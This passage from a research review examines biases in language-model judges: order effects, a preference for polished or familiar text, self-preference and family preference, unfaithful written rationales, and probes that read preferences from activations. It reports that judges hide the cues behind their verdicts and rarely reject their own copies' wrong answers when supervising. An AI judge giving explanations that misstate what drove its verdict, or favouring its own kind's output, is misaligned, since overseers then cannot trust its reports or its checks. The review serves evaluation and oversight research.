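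Whether a judge favors the first or the second answer can also depend on which model wrote them. Guan and Du used GPT-5-mini to compare solutions to problems from a mathematics tournament. It picked the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written both, and 68% of the time when the much weaker Qwen3-8B had. A correction estimated from one model's answers could therefore make verdicts on another's worse. The result also counts against the decomposition by Cai and colleagues, which gives each judge a single bias term, b, for every pair.

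### How often verdicts move, and where they go

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of answers in both orders. The first picks a different answer after the swap in 30 pairs, choosing "A" both times in 20 of them and "B" both times in 10. The second does so in only 10 pairs, choosing "A" both times in all of them. Both judges choose "A" 55% of the time, so counting letters makes them look equally biased, although order decides the first judge's choice in three times as many pairs.

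Ok and colleagues show that a common bias score always mixes these two things. The score is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and it's exactly the product of two factors:

letter bias = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order of the options. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares on those questions. In the example, the product of the two is 0.05 for both judges (0.30 × 0.167 for the first and 0.10 × 0.50 for the second). The identity holds when every option appears equally often under every letter. A question on which the model chooses the same option in every order then adds equally to every letter's count, so only the flipping questions can make the counts uneven.

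They measured both factors in 41 open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with two, four or ten options. One question asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four orders, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three orders, "heat" received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, and the option labelled "A" received the rest. The model had some information about the answer, but its bias toward "A" outweighed that information.

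The results suggest that order mostly affects close calls. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Within a model, flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. When one question flipped and another didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between those probabilities typically 85% of the time. The skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33) but closely related to the model's general preference for particular letters, estimated on separate questions. Dividing that preference out of the probabilities reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate.

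Most of these results come from the probability of the first token. As a check, Ok and colleagues repeated the test with five worked examples before the question, with the model writing its answer directly, and with the model reasoning step by step first. Differences in skew accounted for about 21% of the variation in letter bias with the first-token, five-example and direct-answer methods, and 30% with reasoning, though the margins of error overlapped. The letter habit is therefore not just an artifact of reading the first token. But these percentages describe differences between models, so they don't show whether reasoning reduced the bias.

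They also compared two remedies. One divides each option's probability by the model's estimated preference for that option's letter. The other multiplies each option's probability by its probability when the options appear in reverse order. For two answers, this second remedy is the same as order averaging. The table gives averages for questions with at least three options.

| Remedy | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter for the correct option | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with a stable wrong answer |
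|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| Divide out the letter preference | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Multiply by the reversed order | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

Combining the two orders made answers more stable, but consistently wrong answers increased more than accuracy did. In nine of ten cases where the model became consistently wrong, it settled on the wrong option it had already chosen most often. When there are only two answers, averaging over both orders guarantees the same verdict whichever answer is shown first, so this stability isn't evidence that the verdict is right.

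### What has changed in stronger models

Early studies found strong biases in how models choose answers. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in its prompt, came near the end of it, or were common words in general. Lukassen and colleagues recount that in 2023 another team described chatbot judges that favoured answers because of their position, because of their length, or because the judge had written them. Researchers then traced much of the bias in multiple-choice answers to a preference for particular option letters.

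Lukassen and colleagues ran the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2026 judges hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The study also tested eight typed decision models, most of which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass, without writing anything. All eight changed verdicts after a swap, including versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the steady 2026 judges. The ordinary judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so either the explanation or the fine-tuning could account for the difference. Either way, a steady written verdict doesn't guarantee a steady probability from a related model that answers without explaining.

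Other recent results are less reassuring, partly because they cover smaller or older models. In *FiRE* (2026), a machine translation benchmark, swapping the order of two English-to-Chinese translations changed more than 30% of judgments, averaged over the judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, reports that most of its eight judges leaned towards version B. Only GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean in either condition. *BayesJudge* reports a more extreme case in Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts depended on order for 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one.

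*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges by how far their share of "A" verdicts departs from one half. The departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and was generally smaller in the most capable models and those that reason before giving a verdict. But this measure is again a product of flip rate and skew, so a judge could flip its verdict on many pairs and still score close to zero if it chose "A" about as often as "B".

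### When the more polished answer is the worse one

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't show whether a model prefers polish, so researchers test for this with pairs in which the more polished answer is worse. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a benchmark, LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It has 419 pairs, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. In 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer tends to have the better tone or format. For the largest group, they took an instruction, found a similar but different one, and paired a weak model's answer to the first with a more capable writer's answer to the second. The second answer reads better but responds to the wrong instruction. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the benchmark's pairs, so few of the labels depend on personal taste.

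A judge with no relevant information would be right about half the time. A judge that is right on only 40% of many pairs must be detecting some difference between the answers, because reversing all its verdicts would make 60% of them right. It uses that difference in the wrong direction, which is evidence of a habit rather than mere ignorance.

The way Zeng and colleagues selected the pairs complicates this argument. They ran four judges based on ChatGPT on each candidate pair, in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. A judge whose verdicts were arbitrary but repeatable would be right on half of 1,000 candidate pairs. The filter would keep the 500 it got wrong, so it would score zero on the benchmark without having any consistent habit. ChatGPT's score below chance is therefore weak evidence for the argument. LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon also scored below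 chance, and their scores are better evidence because they took no part in the filtering. Arbitrary errors of their own would have left them near 50%.

GPT-4 did better, but its accuracy depended on the wording of the question. It was right on 73.1% of the adversarial pairs when simply asked for the better answer, and on 80.8% when the prompt also listed rules, such as putting first whether an answer carries out the instruction. The pairs were the same in both cases, so GPT-4 could evidently detect some failures that didn't determine its verdict under the plain question.

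More recent judges can fail in the same way when someone searches for their weaknesses. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite wrong answers to add features that might attract a judge, such as novelty, while keeping the answers wrong as far as possible. They kept any feature that raised the judge's error rate on a separate test. This rule is lenient, so some of the features may be chance findings. The method found 48 features for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 14 for the newer Qwen3-8B. On a benchmark built with this method, four of five powerful models did no better than guessing.

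### A format that hides what the judge can tell

A format can also hide a preference that the judge can express. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared two ways of having GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In one, GPT-5 scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, and the higher score won. In the other, it was given both answers together and replied "A", "B" or "TIE". Landesberg checked the choices against reference scores that came with the data.

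To measure how useful the choices were, he calculated how much of the possible gain over random choice they achieved:

recovery = (average quality of chosen answers − average for random choice) / (average for perfect choice − average for random choice)

If random choice gives an average quality of 0.70 and perfect choice gives 0.80, a recovery of 20% means an average of 0.72.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
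|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The separate scores tied so often because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible values. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it was right 78.5% of the time. The comparison prompt discouraged ties, which explains why there were fewer of them, but forced guesses would have been right only half the time, so the model could use information that its separate scores did not show. Accuracy also rose with the difference in quality, from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest.

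It's less clear that the model already held this information while it was scoring. When it sees both answers, it can look for where they differ, which it can't do when it reads one alone. Another of Landesberg's tests suggests that the scores did hide some of the model's information. On 500 prompts with four answers each, he scored every answer five times and averaged the results. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, and the accuracy of the judge's choices rose slightly, from 48.4% to 51.4%. The model never saw two answers side by side, so the gain came from distinctions that a single rounded score had hidden.

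The headline numbers overstate the advantage of direct comparison because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the overall recovery. Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a smaller test, where Landesberg had the judge choose among four answers by comparing every pair. For GPT-5, recovery on 40 prompts was 68.6% with direct comparison and 79.8% with separate scores. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 12.3% and 26.2% on 100 prompts.

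Guan and Du's results suggest that the criteria a judge uses matter as much as whether it compares solutions or assesses each one separately. They used GPT-5-mini to choose among GPT-5.2's solutions to competition problems. When they asked it a general question about which solution was better, five times per match, the chosen solutions were correct 69.3% of the time. This rose to 78.0% when the judge decided separately whether to approve each solution on specific aspects, such as domain knowledge, and to 82.7% when it compared solutions on the same aspects. A poor result with one general question is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot tell the answers apart.

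### Whether written reasoning removes the habits

A judge that writes out its reasoning might check the answers more carefully, or it might only justify the answer it already favoured. The results depend partly on the kind of reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before replying, made it more robust to every type of bias tested, including position and length. In *FiRE*, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were generally more consistent when the answers were swapped. *Reliability without Validity* predicted that three reasoning judges would have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

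Asking an ordinary model to explain itself before answering has been less effective. With the same rules in the prompt, GPT-4 was right on 80.8% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs when it answered at once and on 76.6% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first also made it less likely to pick the same answer after the order was swapped, which it did 87.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% when it answered at once. Landesberg found that telling a scoring judge to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%, although it wrote more than 40 times as much text.

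*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) challenges the idea that deliberation itself reduces bias. It compares reasoning models from four families with similar models that don't reason, and varies how much the reasoning models think. None of the reasoning models was less biased than its counterpart, and more thinking didn't reliably reduce bias. The questions tested for general cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, so the result may not apply to comparing answers. Still, many studies that find reasoning models to be better judges compare different models, and reasoning models are often newer and more capable in other ways, so deliberation may not explain their advantage.

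The reasons a judge writes are also a poor guide to what produced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges saw the same two answers with invented labels about their origin. They favoured an answer more often when it was labelled "new (2025)" than when it was labelled "old (1950)", and they favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as a model's. Their explanations didn't mention the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the test to other irrelevant cues and again finds that judges rarely acknowledge them, even when the verdicts shift sharply. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this rationalization bias and proposes changing the cue while keeping the texts fixed, then checking whether both the verdict and the explanation stay the same.

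### Stable verdicts and stable habits

If the verdict changes when only the order, labels or wording change, something irrelevant influenced it, at least on that pair. An unchanged verdict shows much less, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass all of these tests.

Rewriting an answer tests for verbal habits more directly than reordering or relabelling the answers, but it's hard to change an answer's style without changing its quality. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which both answers were correct but one was clearer. When they gave the clearer answer an emotional tone, such as anger or cheerfulness, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Some of that fall may be reasonable, since many readers would also think less of an angry solution to a mathematics problem. They also broke the reasoning in the better answer while leaving its conclusion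 intact, which should change the verdict. Without this test, a judge that ignores content altogether could look robust because its verdict stays the same.

When raw verdicts are used in oversight, a judge's lean toward one position can decide the result if the answers always appear in the same order. Randomizing the order makes the lean mostly noise, because neither system is always in the favored position. Suppose GPT-5-mini compared two equally good systems that both write like GPT-5.2, and the new system's answers always came second. At the rates Guan and Du measured, the new system would win about two thirds of the comparisons.

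A judge's preference for polished answers is more dangerous in training than a preference for one position, because polish helps an answer in either position and training will reward it. Before training, an overseer can test the judge on pairs from the actual task in which the better answer is plain and the worse one is polished. The pairs should come from a source that didn't use the same judge to select them, and the overseer needs to know which answer is better without relying on that judge.

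## Comparisons with the probability the model gives the text itself

Polished prose is usually easy for a language model to predict, so a judge that prefers it might only be preferring predictable text. In the simplest form of the habit hypothesis, the judge picks whichever text it finds more probable, and asking about quality has no further effect. Researchers can test this by measuring the probability the model assigns to each text, without asking it anything, and then checking whether it picks the more probable text when asked which is better.

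### Direct and prompted measurement

For two sentences S1 and S2, the direct measurement is the difference between their log-probabilities:

direct difference = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The prompted measurement comes from a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with the sentences numbered 1 and 2. Researchers ask in both orders and average:

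prompted difference = ½ × [ (log P("1") − log P("2")) when S1 is first + (log P("2") − log P("1")) when S1 is second ]

This is order averaging. Both differences are positive when the model favours S1.

Suppose sentence S1 is correct and sentence S2 contains a common mistake. The model gives them log-probabilities of −42.0 and −40.5, so the direct difference is −1.5 and the model is about 4.5 times as likely to write S2. When asked to choose between them, it gives "1" a probability of 0.80 with S1 first, and "2" a probability of 0.55 with S1 second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.20, which average 0.79. This corresponds to a probability of 0.69 for S1, so the model picks the correct sentence.

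The direct difference between two texts' log-probabilities works best on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one feature. It would favour the shorter of two whole answers, so researchers compare those by perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, however long the text is.

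Hu and Levy (2023) made this comparison in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They pointed out that a prompted question tests both whether the model has the information and whether it can report it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement gives "are" more probability than "is". If someone quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, a model that reported perfectly would give them the same probabilities as before.

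Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging grammar. The prompted answers differed from direct measurements of probability, which were usually at least as accurate. The two also matched less closely as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

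### Twenty-one models measured both ways

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison with larger and newer models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 minimal pairs from a grammar benchmark and from examples in a linguistics journal. They used eight prompts to ask about the sentences, some showing both sentences of a pair together and some showing one at a time.

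Most models were accurate by both methods, but the methods agreed much less than their accuracy suggests. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only about 0.25:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters because two accurate methods agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they would still agree on 74.5% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 then means 81% agreement. Out of 100 pairs, each method gets 15 wrong, and the other gets nearly 10 of those 15 right.

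Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared string probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more were more accurate when asked which answer was better. Verdicts that only copied the string probabilities could not be more accurate than those probabilities, so the larger models' verdicts must also draw on something else.

A verdict might still be a rough report of the model's own probabilities, in which case it should match them better than it matches another model's. But similar models have similar probabilities, and every model is most similar to itself, so a better match wouldn't prove special access to its own probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore included versions of the model OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. For every pair of models, they correlated the prompted differences of one with the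 direct differences of the other, using the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed most.

The correlation between verdicts and text probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's verdicts correlated with its own probabilities no better than with those of a nearly identical model. The correlation was significantly lower only when the probabilities came from an unrelated model, and then by about 0.03. When the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's verdicts matched its own probabilities, if anything, slightly less than expected.

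The next experiment used a simpler task, choosing which of two words better continues a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random sequences of words. For these, neither word was correct, so the two methods could not agree simply because both found the right answer. The models again showed no special access to their own probabilities.

A model's verdicts on which answer is better seem to reflect information about language that similar models learn from similar text, and that only partly overlaps with what determines their writing. These results count against two simpler explanations. If the verdicts copied the probability the model gives each string, the two measurements would agree almost perfectly. If the model inspected its own probabilities and reported them with some error, its verdicts would match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's.

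Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently. Their result concerns only access to string probabilities, so a judge could still use information about quality from elsewhere in its activations. The result also doesn't rule out familiarity as one of several influences, particularly for whole answers, which differ in many more ways than minimal pairs do.

### Judges and familiar answers

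The best-known evidence that judges favour familiar answers comes from models that are now old. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared responses from two chatbots. They first measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than people do. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest among eight judges.

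To look for the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity. Most of the six open-weight judges chose the lower-perplexity response more often, and four of the six did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, the pattern was the same whether or not one of the responses was the judge's own. Since every judge assigned lower perplexity to its own responses on average, they proposed that self-preference is a preference for familiar text.

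They couldn't test this on GPT-4 because its perplexities were not available. In the GPT-4 cases they examined, the difference was often stylistic. For example, when asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. As a judge, it preferred that answer to the plain list that people chose.

The comparison with people can also make an accurate judge look biased. Suppose the more familiar response really is better in 80% of a group of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it 80% of the time. People who make a random mistake in a quarter of pairs would choose it only 65% of the time, so the perfect judge would seem overly drawn to familiar text. The judges in this study were far from perfect, so a real bias is the more likely explanation for their results, but the same graph would be much harder to interpret for a strong judge.

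### Answers in different languages

If judges simply prefer familiar text, they should favour answers in English, usually the most common language in their training data. This preference should disappear once perplexity is taken into account. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this with 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. Each judge chose between a correct answer and a wrong one, and the prompt told it to ignore the language.

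Because the correct answer was known, they could separate a preference for English from a judgment of quality:

preference for English = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a preference of 20 points. Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in the other language. Aya-Expanse-32B still favoured English for almost every language, while M-Prometheus-14B, built for judging in many languages, almost always favoured the language of the question.

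A model may assign high perplexity to a correct answer only because it would have phrased the answer differently. To reduce this effect when measuring familiarity, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase both answers as the judge would, and computed perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between the difference in log-perplexity and the judge's log-odds was around −0.3 to −0.4. The judge tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but a correlation of that size accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge also favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

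They then fitted two regressions:

preference = α₀ + α₁ × perplexity difference

preference = β₀ + β₁ × perplexity difference + a separate term for each language

Adding language to a regression that already included perplexity increased R-squared, the share of the variation in preference that the regression explains. The increase was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese. Perplexity alone therefore does not easily explain judges' reluctance to choose Yoruba answers.

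Exactly how much of the variation is due to perplexity and how much to language is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues warn that errors in measuring perplexity would understate its share and overstate that of language. Perplexity per token is also not quite comparable between languages, since many models break Yoruba words into more tokens than English ones. But if a judge is more accurate when the correct answer is in English, it is biased, regardless of how much of the variation is due to perplexity.

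### How far a judge's own answers deserve the preference

A judge may favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be marked right or wrong. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was right and the judge chose its own, the strongest judges were usually correct. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of such cases and a Llama model of similar size in 95.2%. On the other two tasks, the figures were between 81% and 89%.

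Most of these preferences were therefore for the right answer, but that doesn't show that the judge recognised it as right. If a strong model's answer is the correct one in 95 out of 100 such pairs, it could be correct 95% of the time by always choosing its own answer, without reading either one. The same problem affects their finding that models which are better at a task are also better judges of it (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). The accuracy of a judge that always chose its own answer would also rise with its skill at the task.

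Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right are more informative. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of these cases on MATH500 and in 73% on the factual questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but a judge that cannot solve the problem can also choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

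excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

The judge's own wrong answer and another model's wrong answer are each compared with the same better answer. On MATH500, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 28.3%, which would look like self-preference if it had not given other models' wrong answers 2.1 points more. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded the baseline set by other models' wrong answers. The results were similar when the comparisons included only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge.

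Some self-preference remained, and about half of the individual tests were still statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-72B, the excess was 20.0 points on MATH500 and 19.3 on the factual questions. These figures come from only 20 and 50 questions, respectively, because strong models make few mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the new baseline, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models often got worse.

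### Related models and a shared taste

A preference for familiar text should also lead a judge to favour answers from other models by the same developer, since these tend to write alike. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families make 9,312 judgments of answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mixes family preference with answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased and the Yi judge looked neutral, but Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same answers. On average, Qwen's answers received 0.620 of the available support from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three. Yi's received 0.497 from the Yi judge and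 0.421 from the others. The difference was 7.6 percentage points in both cases. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Better answer quality is unlikely to explain the family effect, since the analysis compares different judges of the same answers. The effect also hardly changed when the researchers added verdicts from two human annotators, although the annotators agreed with each other on only two thirds of the pairs.

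They also recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Adding the difference in log-probability to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even comparison, the expected support for an answer from the judge's own family would fall from 0.57 to 0.53.

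Awuni and colleagues call the 61% reduction descriptive, partly because coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a variable is added. The reduction doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, since something else, such as similar training, might make the judge both better able to predict a related model's answers and more likely to prefer them.

Models also share preferences across families. In 2025 Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between human and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Each of the five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model especially liked its own writing:

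share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ if writer and chooser are the same model

The writer effect measures how much every model favors a particular writer, and the chooser effect measures how much a particular model favors model-written text in general. The own-model premium, γ, was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would probably have detected a premium of 3.4 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question. He didn't measure perplexity, so the models' shared preference could be for familiar text, for a style that developers reward, or for both.

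Newer models can prefer their own work much more strongly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 2.94 positions, although its answers came fourth overall. The other judges' rankings are an imperfect measure of quality, but quality alone would not make every judge rank its own answers higher than the others did. The results probably depend heavily on the judge. Żatuchin cites a test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

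### Self-preference without familiar wording

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten recent models each picked 20 items from the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. No model wrote any text, so no judge could favour its own phrasing. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by chance.

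Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and the judges' severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. This is consistent with ordinary self-preference depending on wording, but judges could also have a weaker preference for their own story ingredients than for their own finished answers.

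The researchers then labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of these labels were false. On each of the four criteria, scores were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the label was "your own selection", whoever had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. Neither the quality nor the string probability of the selection can explain this bias, because it comes from the label.

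### When good text is also familiar text

Developers train models to write good answers, so good answers become more probable. Even a judge that responds only to quality will therefore tend to choose the text the model finds more probable. Adding human quality labels to the analysis helps separate quality from probability, but not completely if the labels contain errors.

For example, suppose a judge's log-odds follow true quality exactly. Familiarity correlates 0.6 with quality, and human labels correlate 0.7 with it because people make mistakes unrelated to familiarity. If a researcher puts all the variables on the same scale and predicts the judge's log-odds from the labels and familiarity, familiarity gets a weight of 0.37. It gets this weight even though it has no influence on the judge, because it carries information about quality that the labels miss.

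Controlling for familiarity can cause the opposite error. If a judge favours answers from related models partly because they are clear, and clear answers are also easy to predict, including perplexity in the regression will hide some of the effect of clarity. This could account for part of the 61% reduction that Awuni and colleagues found.

If string probability alone decided verdicts, the two would correlate almost perfectly. Song and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both found correlations far too low for that. But these correlations don't show how much familiarity contributes, because a modest correlation is compatible with a real influence or with none.

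Measuring that influence requires rewording answers without changing their quality. A 2025 study that Żatuchin reviews came close by rewriting both answers in the same style, which reduced self-preference by a third to a half. This suggests style accounts for a good part of self-preference, though rewriting can also change quality by making an answer clearer or less clear. A cleaner test would use the same correct proof written in usual and unusual notation.

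### A model that supervises its own kind

Suppose a developer uses a model to check the work of a copy of itself, and the copy is right 95% of the time. A supervisor that approved everything would also be right 95% of the time but would catch no errors. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can supervise copies of itself. The developer needs to know how often the model rejects its own wrong answers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B rarely rejected them, even when the right answer was shown alongside.

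If the supervisor can't solve the problem, as Roytburg and colleagues found in most cases, another model of similar ability would often fail too. The developer would then need a more capable judge or an outside check, such as running the code. If the supervisor favours its own answers in particular, a judge from another model family should help.

When Awuni and colleagues compared their balanced panel with panels in which one judge was related to one of the competing models, 18.5% of outcomes changed. The average family lift of 6.7 points is also large compared with the typical gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot ranking, although the two figures measure different things.

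A judge from another model family will still share the general preference for model-written text. If five models prefer the same answer, they may have detected its quality separately, or they may all favor the same kind of prose, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges. A developer can estimate this shared preference by including answers written by people and comparing the models' choices with those of human experts, as Laurito and colleagues' data made possible for product descriptions.

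Hiding who wrote an answer is an easy precaution that removes the label effect Chae and colleagues found, but it does not remove familiar wording from the answer. If the judge's verdicts are then used as training data, the model learns to write more of what is familiar to the judge, and a judge of the same kind will be even more likely to favor its next answers.

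## Probes that read preferences from internal activations

A judge model's activations could hold information about quality that reaches neither of its outputs, the verdict and the probability it gives to a text. Since 2025 several groups have used probes to look for such information, and most found that a probe agrees with human labels more often than the judge's own verdict does. It is harder to tell whether the probe detects knowledge the judge already had or has learned something from the labels.

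### Reading a preference from two finished sentences

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, adapted a method that others had used to identify which statements a model treats as true. The prompt shows two texts, Choice 1 and Choice 2, and asks, for example, which is more coherent. The researchers then write two versions of the reply themselves, one that ends by naming Choice 1 and one that ends by naming Choice 2. Together they form a contrast pair.

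The model reads both versions of the prompt, and the researchers record its activations at the last token, "1" or "2", as vectors φ₁ and φ₂. The vectors share most of their content because the prompts are identical up to that token. They differ because the tokens differ, and perhaps also because only one of the finished sentences fits the model's information about the texts.

The effect of the token itself is roughly the same in every contrast pair, so it shows up in the averages. The researchers compute the mean vector μ₁ over all the versions ending in "1" and the mean μ₂ over all those ending in "2". They subtract these means and take the difference:

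d = (φ₁ − μ₁) − (φ₂ − μ₂)

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and there are two questions. In question P the first text is better, and the activations are (5, 2) after "1" and (3, 0) after "2". In question Q the second text is better, and the activations are (7, 2) after "1" and (5, 4) after "2". The mean activations are (6, 2) after "1" and (4, 2) after "2". Subtracting these means before taking the difference gives a d of (0, 2) for P and (0, −2) for Q, and the sign of the second number shows which text is better. Without subtracting the means, the differences would be (2, 2) and (2, −2), where the first number reflects only the change from "2" to "1". Subtracting the means also removes any constant lean towards Choice 1.

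If labels are available, logistic regression finds the weights w that best predict them:

P(first text is better) = σ(w·d)

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability. Without labels, the researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which d varies most. In the example, this is the second number. This method assumes that the largest remaining difference is whether the sentence fits what the model has learned. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group contains the questions where the first text is better. Someone still has to determine that, but a few clear cases are enough.

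Neither subtraction removes features that vary from question to question. For example, if the activations also encode whether the last token names the longer text, that information stays in d, and either method can pick it up.

### Probes against prompting and fine-tuning

Maiya and colleagues tested 15 models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. On the chatbot comparisons of MT-Bench, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8 and beat order-averaged prompting. (F1 measures accuracy by balancing false alarms against missed cases.) Three other datasets, NEWSROOM, SummEval and HANNA, contain human ratings of summaries and stories for qualities such as coherence or surprise. Another three, ROCStories, MCTACO and CaTeRS, test common sense, for instance with questions about which of two endings fits a story.

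On these six datasets, the label-free probes beat order-averaged prompting in every comparison except one, which involved the smallest Qwen model. A label-free probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger model from the same family.

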